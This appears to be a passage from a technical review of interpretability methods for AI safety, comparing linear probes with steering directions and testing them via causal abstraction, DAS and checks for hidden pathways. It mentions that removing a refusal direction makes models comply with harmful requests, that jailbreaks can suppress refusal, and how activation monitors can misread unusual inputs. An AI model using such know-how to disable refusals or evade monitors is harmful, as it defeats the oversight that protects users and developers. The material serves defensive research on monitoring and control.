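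A mismatch in the texts explains much of why sentiment at first looked like an exception, with the best probes steering about as well as δ. The probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. With the same texts for both, the direction at λ equal to the average variance steered 22 to 54 percent as strongly as δ, compared with 76 to 100 percent before. Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where the same kind of direction steered 30 percent more strongly than δ, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had made δ much less effective.

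These results concern the likelihood of answers or words, which can shift without changing what the model writes. In a separate test, Sadeghi and Becker counted answers to 4,000 trivia questions. They steered toward "unknown", the direction from questions the model could answer to those it couldn't. They classed a wrong answer as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and as confident if the model repeated it in four or five.

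| Increase in "I don't know", in points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, steering along δ | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, steering along the probe's direction | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, steering along δ | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Here the probe's direction changed behavior nearly as well as δ in two of the models, so a direction that detects well does not always steer poorly. The last row is more worrying for a safety claim because steering had little effect on the errors that the model made consistently. An average over all errors would have hidden this.

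### The angle between detection and control

If two directions can differ this much, the angle between them might predict whether steering will work. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using Gemma-2-2B with one behavior that was easy to steer and one that wasn't.

Output format was the easy case. When asked for JSON, a common data format, the model always put code-block markers around it unless the prompt told it not to. A language model's last step has a vector for each token, and moving an activation along that vector makes the token more likely. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the vector for the code-block marker from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated activations with and without the markers. Adding a push along it of only 0.6 percent of the activation's length in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers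 every time and left the JSON valid and the answers correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens had this effect.

Galeone and colleagues used the same vector for detection and control in this case, so the angle between the two is exactly zero, though they describe it as near 0 degrees. When they instead built a detector from the activations, it was almost perpendicular to the vector that controlled the behavior.

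The hard behavior was hallucination, specifically confident answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. To control the behavior, Galeone and colleagues used a refusal direction, which favors openings such as "No" and "cannot" over "Yes" and "The". Their main detection direction favors cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "Paris". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 (about 83 degrees), and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Two random directions in that space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

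I doubt we can learn much about the model from the 83-degree angle, because the two word lists overlap. In both lists, "I" counts for the behavior and "The" counts against it, while "It" counts for the behavior in one and against it in the other. If the tokens' vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. It could also explain why the angle hardly varied between models, or between Gemma before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

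A detector built from activations gives better evidence. The difference between the average activations for invented and real entities also separated the two perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Adding this difference to the activations made the model refuse less and invent more.

Steering did change the model's behavior in some tests, however. Pushing along the cautious-openings direction reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent, and the model refused none of 50 real questions. Compared with no steering, pushing along that direction rotated 15 degrees toward refusal raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent on obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent on subtler ones. The rotation may not have caused the increase, because this test didn't include the unrotated direction, and in an earlier test on 20 questions every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced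 between 80 and 90 percent refusals.

Galeone and colleagues reject the angle as a predictor. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity without any steering. Many directions can also detect the same property. Their two detectors for invented entities, for example, were nearly perpendicular. They suggest testing instead whether the direction that controls the behavior also detects it. That direction detected format almost perfectly, but its AUROC for hallucination was about 0.7.

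The same problem affects a stronger claim by Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They wanted a model's answers about climate to emphasize a chosen value, such as factual accuracy or social justice. They trained probes to predict whether a question involves each value, but steered with the average change in activations when the model is prompted with a persona that stresses the value. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosines between the probe directions and the steering directions were only 0.01 to 0.09, and they call the probe directions "causally inert".

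Their steering results don't support that description. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a judge compared steered answers with unsteered ones, where 50 percent would mean no effect. It judged that the steered answer emphasized the intended value more in 55.5 percent of comparisons when the probe directions were used and in 55.2 percent when the persona directions were used. After subtracting the average rate for the other three values, the net effects were 5.8 and 5.9 points. Pan and colleagues corrected for the overlap among the persona directions, which raised their net effect to 14.0 points. The persona directions were therefore a better starting point for the method, but before the correction the probe directions worked about as well.

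The labels alone could explain the small cosines. A question can involve social justice whether or not the answer emphasizes it, so a probe for the question won't necessarily find the direction that changes the answer. Li and colleagues' two safety probes differed in the same way, with one predicting harm in the request and the other harm in the reply.

### Weak probes and weak pushes

A failed steering test is convincing only if the probe was good and the activations were moved far enough to matter. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran one of the largest tests, studying how Gemma-2-9B handles mistakes in its own step-by-step reasoning. They altered one step of a correct solution and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

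Linear probes predicted whether the model would follow the mistake with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Jia and Mu then steered along the probe's direction at layer 21, and also tested other layers and datasets. In 11,556 steered generations, no setting reliably changed how the model responded to the mistake. Steering changed none of the 726 cases in which the model had ignored the mistake. Steering along four random directions did no better or worse.

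When steering along the probe's direction and along random directions both have no effect, the experiment can't show whether the probe's direction is irrelevant or the push was too weak. A follow-up makes a weak push the more plausible explanation. Jia and Mu steered along eight probe-derived directions together, and the strongest setting changed 14 of the 57 cases where the model followed the mistake (25 percent, 95 percent interval 15 to 37). No single-direction setting changed more than 5 percent. So the probes had found something that affects behavior, but steering along one direction at the tested strengths wasn't enough.

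*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) focuses mainly on probe quality. Capitulation here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. For each question, Aamir and Bin Adil compared activations from conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer with activations from those in which it held firm. Comparing within questions keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. They then removed the direction at every layer and measured how often the model switched.

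| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switched before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest of the three directions clearly reduced switching, and about three quarters of the switches remained. The 1.5B direction had no clear effect, even though it had predicted switching better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, so a statistically significant probe did not guarantee an effect.

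Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three directions, each in a different model. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a drop as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama interval excludes a drop that large, but 13 percent of the generations in that experiment, with and without removal, were repetitive loops. If the pattern holds, removal should have no effect in a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose direction scored 0.720, but they put off that test to save money. The perfect hallucination probe also shows that a high AUROC isn't enough to establish causal relevance. Still, a weak probe is a good reason to distrust a null result.

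### Which parts of the probe's direction matter

A probe's direction can combine components that the later layers use with others that they ignore. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break an activation down into features and rebuild it from them. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength f_i by a fixed vector d_i and adds up the results:

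h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_k d_k

Training favors accurate copies that use few features at a time, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something recognizable. The autoencoder in this study had 16,384 features. Its copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, so the analysis misses part of each activation.

Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum, it splits up in the same way. Feature i contributes f_i × (w · d_i), its strength times its alignment with the probe. The experiment then proceeds as follows:

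1. The experimenters tell Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements are true or false. A probe at layer 20 separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.
2. They rank the features by the size of w · d_i, which gives the features most aligned with the probe.
3. They rank the features again by how strongly a small change in each one affects the model's preference for "True" over "False".
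4. They form groups of equal size: features near the top of both lists, features near the top of the probe's list only, and random features.
5. They remove each group by subtracting its f_i d_i terms from the activation, then run the remaining layers. They record whether the answer flips, how far the probe's score moves, and whether the model still answers with "True" or "False".

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would have given fewer than one. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared ones. The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips didn't come from broken text.

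The probe-only features are the dangerous ones for enforcement, because changing them moves the probe's score but leaves most answers unchanged. The contrast was smaller on statements the experimenters had not used for the rankings, where changing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and changing probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

A further comparison shows that the probe itself was better than the headline result suggests. These are averages over five runs, with 16 features removed each time:

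| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score, counting both strength and alignment | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the top row changed both the probe's score and the answers most. Alignment alone predicted these changes poorly because it doesn't account for how active a feature is. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the model used some of the information the probe read.

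The flips didn't make the model more honest, either. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The experimenters had removed a signal that favored answering "True", not the intention to deceive. These results come from one model and one layer.

### The refusal direction

The best-known success with this method involves refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions at different layers and token positions by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then chose among them by their effect on behavior. In each model, they found a single direction that made the model comply with harmful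 requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added.

This is much stronger evidence of control than most of the studies above provide. It covers many models, shows that the intervention can both induce and prevent refusals, and concerns what the models write. It also means anyone who can edit a model's activations has a way to disable its refusals. But it isn't evidence that an accurate probe will provide a good steering direction, because Arditi and colleagues chose their direction for how well it steered.

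*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the main later findings that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, so the direction Arditi and colleagues found is not unique. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, which they read at the end of the user's instruction, from one for refusal, which they read at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

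The separation between harmfulness and refusal is useful for monitoring, because a harmfulness probe may still flag a request after a jailbreak has worked. But it can be a problem for enforcement, because a developer who trains a probe on harmful and harmless requests may find the harmfulness direction, and moving activations along it won't necessarily restore the refusal.

Steering works well for refusal and poorly elsewhere, probably in part because of how researchers choose the direction, though no study has varied the possible reasons one at a time. The refusal direction had to pass a behavioral test before anyone used it, and the format direction came directly from the tokens it was meant to promote, while probe directions have only passed a test of detection.

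Whether steering works also depends on the behavior. A chat model can already refuse or comply, write JSON with or without markers, and, in LiSeCo's language tests, continue in English or Spanish. The first few tokens largely determine which it does, so a small push at the right moment can change the outcome. A push is less likely to make the model answer a hard question correctly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it, then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. None consistently raised the success rate on held-out questions, although the tests were small. One adapter increased its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

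We would expect this if the model lacks the knowledge, because a direction that represents "this answer will be wrong" doesn't contain the right answer. In Sadeghi and Becker's trivia test, steering toward "unknown" also produced many more abstentions but corrected few wrong answers, roughly as many as random directions did. But having the right answer available isn't enough. A model that capitulates has just given the correct answer and could repeat it, yet removing the best capitulation direction prevented only about a quarter of the switches.

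### A necessity check for safety probes

An independent researcher has proposed a routine check for probes that developers rely on for safety. The check distinguishes between using a probe's direction to detect a behavior, to steer it, and to silence it, which means making it rarer by removing the direction. The proposal treats silencing as the decisive test, because a large enough push along a direction that is only correlated with the behavior can also change it. In the researcher's experiments on refusal and sycophancy in four model families, steering worked with every direction, but removing several of them did not make the behavior rarer.

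Those experiments are also evidence against always preferring the mean difference. In Gemma-2, removing the mean difference for refusal moved the refusal rate 3 points in the wrong direction, while removing a logistic-regression direction worked. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the mean difference worked and the logistic-regression direction had no effect. The proposed explanation is that the mean difference sometimes consists largely of an irrelevant difference between the two classes, such as formality or length.

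The check therefore computes the mean difference twice for each version of the model, the second time after removing the direction along which activations vary most within the classes. If the two results have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the developer uses the first, and otherwise the second. The developer then removes the chosen direction at every token and calculates a 95 percent interval for the change in behavior. The direction passes if the interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero, and otherwise the check raises an alarm.

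A direction that the model uses only weakly can pass any removal test, including this one, so an enforcement method would still need a steering test with the same edit and strength that the method uses.

The researcher has doubts about the threshold of 0.80, which came from the same experiments that the check was meant to explain. The cosines fell into two groups, with none between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have sorted them identically. The researcher is least confident that the value will carry over to features other than refusal and sycophancy. This weakness matters less because the threshold only decides which direction to test. A bad choice would be more likely to cause a false alarm than to let a useless direction pass, and a developer who doesn't trust the threshold can test both directions, using a stricter interval to account for the second test.

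## Testing the probe's variable with causal abstraction

Causal abstraction lets a researcher predict what the network should do on each prompt. The researcher writes down a small causal model of how the network produces its answer, makes matching changes to both, and checks whether their answers agree. Removal and steering tests can show that a direction affects behavior, but they usually don't provide such predictions.

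### Matching a network to a small causal model

A causal model here is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task with two pairs of objects as an example. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One causal model for the task is:

- B₁ = whether the first pair matches
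- B₂ = whether the second pair matches
- Answer = "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same, otherwise "no"

A network could answer every question correctly without computing anything like B₁. The causal model therefore has to predict what happens under interventions too:

τ(network after intervention i) = causal model after intervention ω(i)

Here ω(i) is the change to the causal model that corresponds to i, and τ maps the network's state to values of the causal model's variables. If the equation holds for all the interventions under consideration, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

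Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input but replace part of an activation with the same part from a source input. Suppose the base is A A B C, where only the first pair matches, and the source is D E F F, where only the second does. The correct answer to each is "no". If we copy B₁ from the source into the base, neither pair counts as matching, so the causal model predicts "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", that is good evidence that the copied part carries B₁, because copying the source's answer would have produced "no".

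Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction.

### Learning which part to swap

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of hidden units. In a small network trained on the pairs task, Atticus Geiger and others found no group of hidden units that matched B₁ and B₂, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, DAS rotates the base and source activations, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the outputs match the causal model's predictions.

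When the swap involves a single direction v of length 1, it simplifies to

h′ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] × v

A probe already supplies a direction, v = w/‖w‖, so we can test it without more training. Replacing the base activation's component along v with the source's gives w · h′ = w · h_source. The edited activation therefore has exactly the source's probe score, while everything perpendicular to w stays as it was in the base. DAS may learn a direction different from w, and success with that direction wouldn't show that an edit along w works.

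### Testing whether harmfulness decides refusal

Take the hypothesis that a model represents whether a request is harmful, and that this variable decides whether it refuses. The causal model has one variable, H, and one rule, which is to refuse if H is true. It makes four kinds of prediction:

| Base request | Source request | Predicted reply after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Complies |
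| Harmless | Harmful | Refuses |
| Harmful | Another harmful one | Refuses |
| Harmless | Another harmless one | Complies |

The experimenter collects requests that the model refuses or answers as the hypothesis predicts, and pairs those that differ in as few words as possible. The experimenter then swaps the probe's component at a chosen layer and token, and a judge who doesn't know the prediction labels each reply as a refusal or not.

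Overall accuracy can mislead. With 100 pairs of each kind, a swap that never changes anything still agrees with 200 of the 400 predictions. Or suppose copying from harmless requests stops 90 of 100 refusals, copying from harmful requests produces only 20 of 100, and the other two rows match the predictions perfectly. The accuracy is then 77.5 percent, although the swap rarely makes the model refuse. It is better to report each row separately, next to the results for a random direction and for a swap of the whole activation.

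High agreement in every row would show that the probe's direction carries something that turns refusal on and off, at least over the range of scores these requests produce. It might not be harmfulness, because the answer in this causal model is just H, so a direction that represents "refuse" would also pass. A second task could help separate the two. If the language model also has to classify requests as dangerous or safe, copying harmfulness should change its classifications, but copying a decision to refuse might not.

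Even perfect agreement would not justify an allowed region of low harmfulness scores. If the hypothesis is right, lowering the score on a harmful request makes the model comply, so a developer who wants refusals would have to keep the score on such requests high. A low score might be the right constraint for a probe that detects harmful replies, but that probe would need its own causal model and test.

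The test also covers only part of any allowed region. Every swap uses a score that some real request produced, but an enforcement method may set the score to a value that few requests produce. This causal model also doesn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones among those that aren't refusals.

### The subspace illusion

A swap can change the output exactly as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use the swapped direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

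Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0). Swapping the first number has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping the second has no effect because it is 0 in both. But now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2:

v · (h_source − h_base) = 2/√2 = √2

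h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens on ordinary inputs, and the output changes. The swap combines a difference in the first number with the second number's influence on the output. Copying the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

In Makelov and colleagues' version, a third hidden number carries the input to the output. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. With a base of −1 and a source of 1, a swap along (1, 1, 0) changes (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for the source input. This happens for every pair of inputs, so interchange accuracy is perfect even though the direction doesn't include the third number.

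Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each prompt names two people, says that one gives something to the other, and stops before the recipient's name. If John is giving something to Mary, the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, first among the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8 and then in the full activation h after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden units have no effect on anything later in the model.

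The table's third column shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 percent means the model on average prefers the other name.

| Location | What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP hidden units | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP hidden units | Learned direction, minus its part with no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
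| Activation h | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Activation h | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Activation h | Learned direction, minus the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that later layers can't read, and swapping all the units slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Such an effect is therefore weak evidence that training put the information there.

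The results are more reassuring for h, which is the input to most of the safety probes discussed so far. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in h that leaves all later parts of the model unaffected, and they consider the illusion less likely there.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think directions like these reflect how networks actually represent information, and that a good method should be able to find them.

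They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The model does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time, so they take an interchange accuracy of 4 percent to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Their own experiments gave similar figures, about 4 percent for the MLP and 70 percent for h. In an earlier study of Alpaca, a larger language model, DAS reached about 85 percent even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

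Both accuracy and the change in the model's preference for the correct name are worth reporting. Makelov and colleagues argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for one component, because several components often contribute to the same answer. Three components that each reduce the preference by half its original size would together reverse it. Wu and colleagues point out that the preference measure can show a large drop when the model's behavior hasn't changed. For example, if the model's probability for the correct name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, its preference drops by about half.

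Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in factual recall, where a swap can make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that these directions were trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. The refusal hypothesis has a similar weakness because its only variable is the answer itself, so anyone who learns a direction for it should test it on requests not used in training.

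Their most technical objection concerns the test for illusions, which removes the ineffective part of a direction and checks whether the swap still works. In the three-number network, Makelov and colleagues accept (0, 0, 1) as the genuine direction. Removing its ineffective part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, a swap with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail the test.

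That result depends on using the shortened vector as it is. If we rescale it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse. The illusory direction then passes too, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and trimming either candidate leaves that direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right to doubt the test in this network, though the reason is that it can't tell the two candidates apart, not that it rejects the genuine one. In GPT-2's MLP, hundreds of directions affect the output, so trimming can give different results for different candidates.

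### Why the illusion matters more for monitoring

Suppose a monitor reads the direction (1, 1, 0) in the three-number network. On ordinary inputs it tracks the output perfectly, but only because the first number always equals the third. If an unusual prompt changes the third number and not the first, the output changes but the monitor's reading stays the same. The successful swap would have given the developer false confidence that the monitor was reading the cause of the behavior. The monitor's accuracy on held-out data is still good evidence that it will be accurate on similar inputs, but weaker evidence that it will be accurate on different ones.

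A developer enforcing a constraint wants to change the output, and the edit in this example does. An edit that reliably produces refusals is useful even if the model never refuses that way by itself. The developer still has to test the edit in many contexts, because a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs did not influence the model's outputs during training, so nobody knows how it will behave.

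### When a direction has more effect than the whole activation

In the MLP, one direction had a larger effect than all the hidden units together. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let ∇s be the gradient of the output's raw score, as before. For small changes,

effect of a swap along v ≈ (∇s · v) × (v · Δ)

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal ∇s · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

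For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and ∇s = (1, 1). Copying everything has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and ∇s has an effect of 1.21, and copying only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If ∇s is (0, 1) instead, copying everything has no effect, but copying only along the halfway direction, (1, 1)/√2, has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the subspace illusion.

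DAS is usually trained to raise the probability of the target answer, so it favors directions that have a larger effect than copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last layer and last token, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction DAS learned had three times that effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. At earlier layers, directions from ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole-activation copy at most locations, including some where the copy had no significant effect.

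These results also change how we should read benchmarks that rank such methods by the size of their effects. On CausalGym, a set of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the training objective. Interchange accuracy can hide the same excess because it records only which answer scores highest.

For a safety probe, copying the whole activation provides a reference that requires no training. If a learned direction has a much larger effect at the same layer and token, the extra effect doesn't reflect what the model does on ordinary inputs. However, the reference isn't an upper limit on what the model can do. In one case with Pythia-410m, copying the activations of two words had about 120 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input.

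### Alignment maps that can match anything

DAS as described so far can only rotate activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows curved, nonlinear maps between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on these maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, provided that:

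- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because each activation identifies its input, so a powerful enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the variables can have a combination of values that no single input produces. The map can assign that combination to any activation that leads to the required output, so the network contributes little beyond supplying such activations.

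Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps in practice. On the pairs task, nonlinear maps worked as well at the third layer of a trained network as at earlier ones. Linear maps worked worse at the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the variables are no longer there. The most complex nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of over 80 percent on a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

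They found the same thing in language models. On the task with two names, nonlinear maps matched a simple algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

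There were two important exceptions. On the pairs task, no map got much above 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from it, probably because the maps were too small. On the names task, the nonlinear map failed when the test names differed from the training names, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that a network implements an algorithm when only a very complex map connects the two, because the map would still let an experimenter control the network. But they argue that such a map rarely explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do on untested inputs, and the algorithm can help only if the network handles them the same way as the tested ones.

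Geiger and colleagues consider it reasonable to restrict the maps to linear ones, partly because later layers can easily read linear information. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation, though small recurrent networks do have such variables. They also cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a model will succeed on a variant of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. They don't claim that linear maps will be right for every system.

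The defense is convincing, but it makes generalization the test and linearity a useful rule of thumb. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are more informative, but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy.

The theorem poses little threat to a test that swaps a linear probe's own component, because the direction is fixed before the test and nothing in the swap can adapt to the desired outputs. It matters much more for learned nonlinear maps, including any a developer might build on a nonlinear encoder like SaP's. In that case, the developer should repeat the test on a copy of the model with random weights, and on requests with new topics and wording. High agreement on the random copy would mean that the map itself was producing the agreement.

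### Activations that the model never produces

Even a restricted map can create an activation unlike any the model produces by itself, because a swap combines parts of two different activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the ordinary activations for a class fill a circle of radius r around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its center. The paper also measures such departures in language models for DAS, for edits that add the difference between two averages, and for activations rebuilt by sparse autoencoders.

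A departure is harmless for most purposes if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result only if it is positive:

| Activation | Value | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
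| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| First class B activation plus the difference between class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the edit, the network answers A as intended, but only because of a unit that is silent for every real example of A.

This can be a problem for enforcement too. In an extended version of the example, the answer also depends on a number supplied by the context. The edited network outputs A when that number is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above. Without the edit, the number would have to exceed 1 to produce C. A developer who tested the edit only with numbers below 0.75 would have missed this change.

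Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a term to DAS's training that keeps edited activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model, a small weight on this term reduced the departures without lowering interchange accuracy. In small artificial networks, training with a version of this term alone also made the learned directions work better on classes they hadn't been trained on. However, Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

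*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether researchers can detect these pathways. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the benchmark's prompts, so the models' answers don't change, but an intervention can activate them. After an intervention succeeds, Liu and Chen can switch the planted pathways off. If the answer reverts, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

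They compared several ways of detecting such cases. The table shows each method's AUROC among successful interventions on Pythia-6.9B, for choosing "he" or "she" and for choosing a singular or plural verb. "Distance" is how far the edited activation lies from the nearest natural one. "Clamping" forces later MLP units back into the ranges they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The last method first moves the units' combined values closer to natural combinations.

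| Task | Planted pathway | Distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | New units, normally silent | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Pronoun | One existing unit | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pronoun | 64 existing units | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pronoun | 128 units, each within its normal range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Verb | New units, normally silent | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
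| Verb | One existing unit | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Verb | 64 existing units | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Verb | 128 units, each within its normal range | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Distance did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, which means interventions with the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations. A developer can't rule out a hidden pathway by showing that an edited activation looks ordinary. Clamping, which Liu and Chen designed for cases where single units leave their normal ranges, worked well in those cases but much less well when only the combination of values was unusual. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, even the last method scored 0.48 for such combinations, so this problem remains unsolved.

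Training the swapped direction made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5 percent. The penalty didn't help when they prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information.

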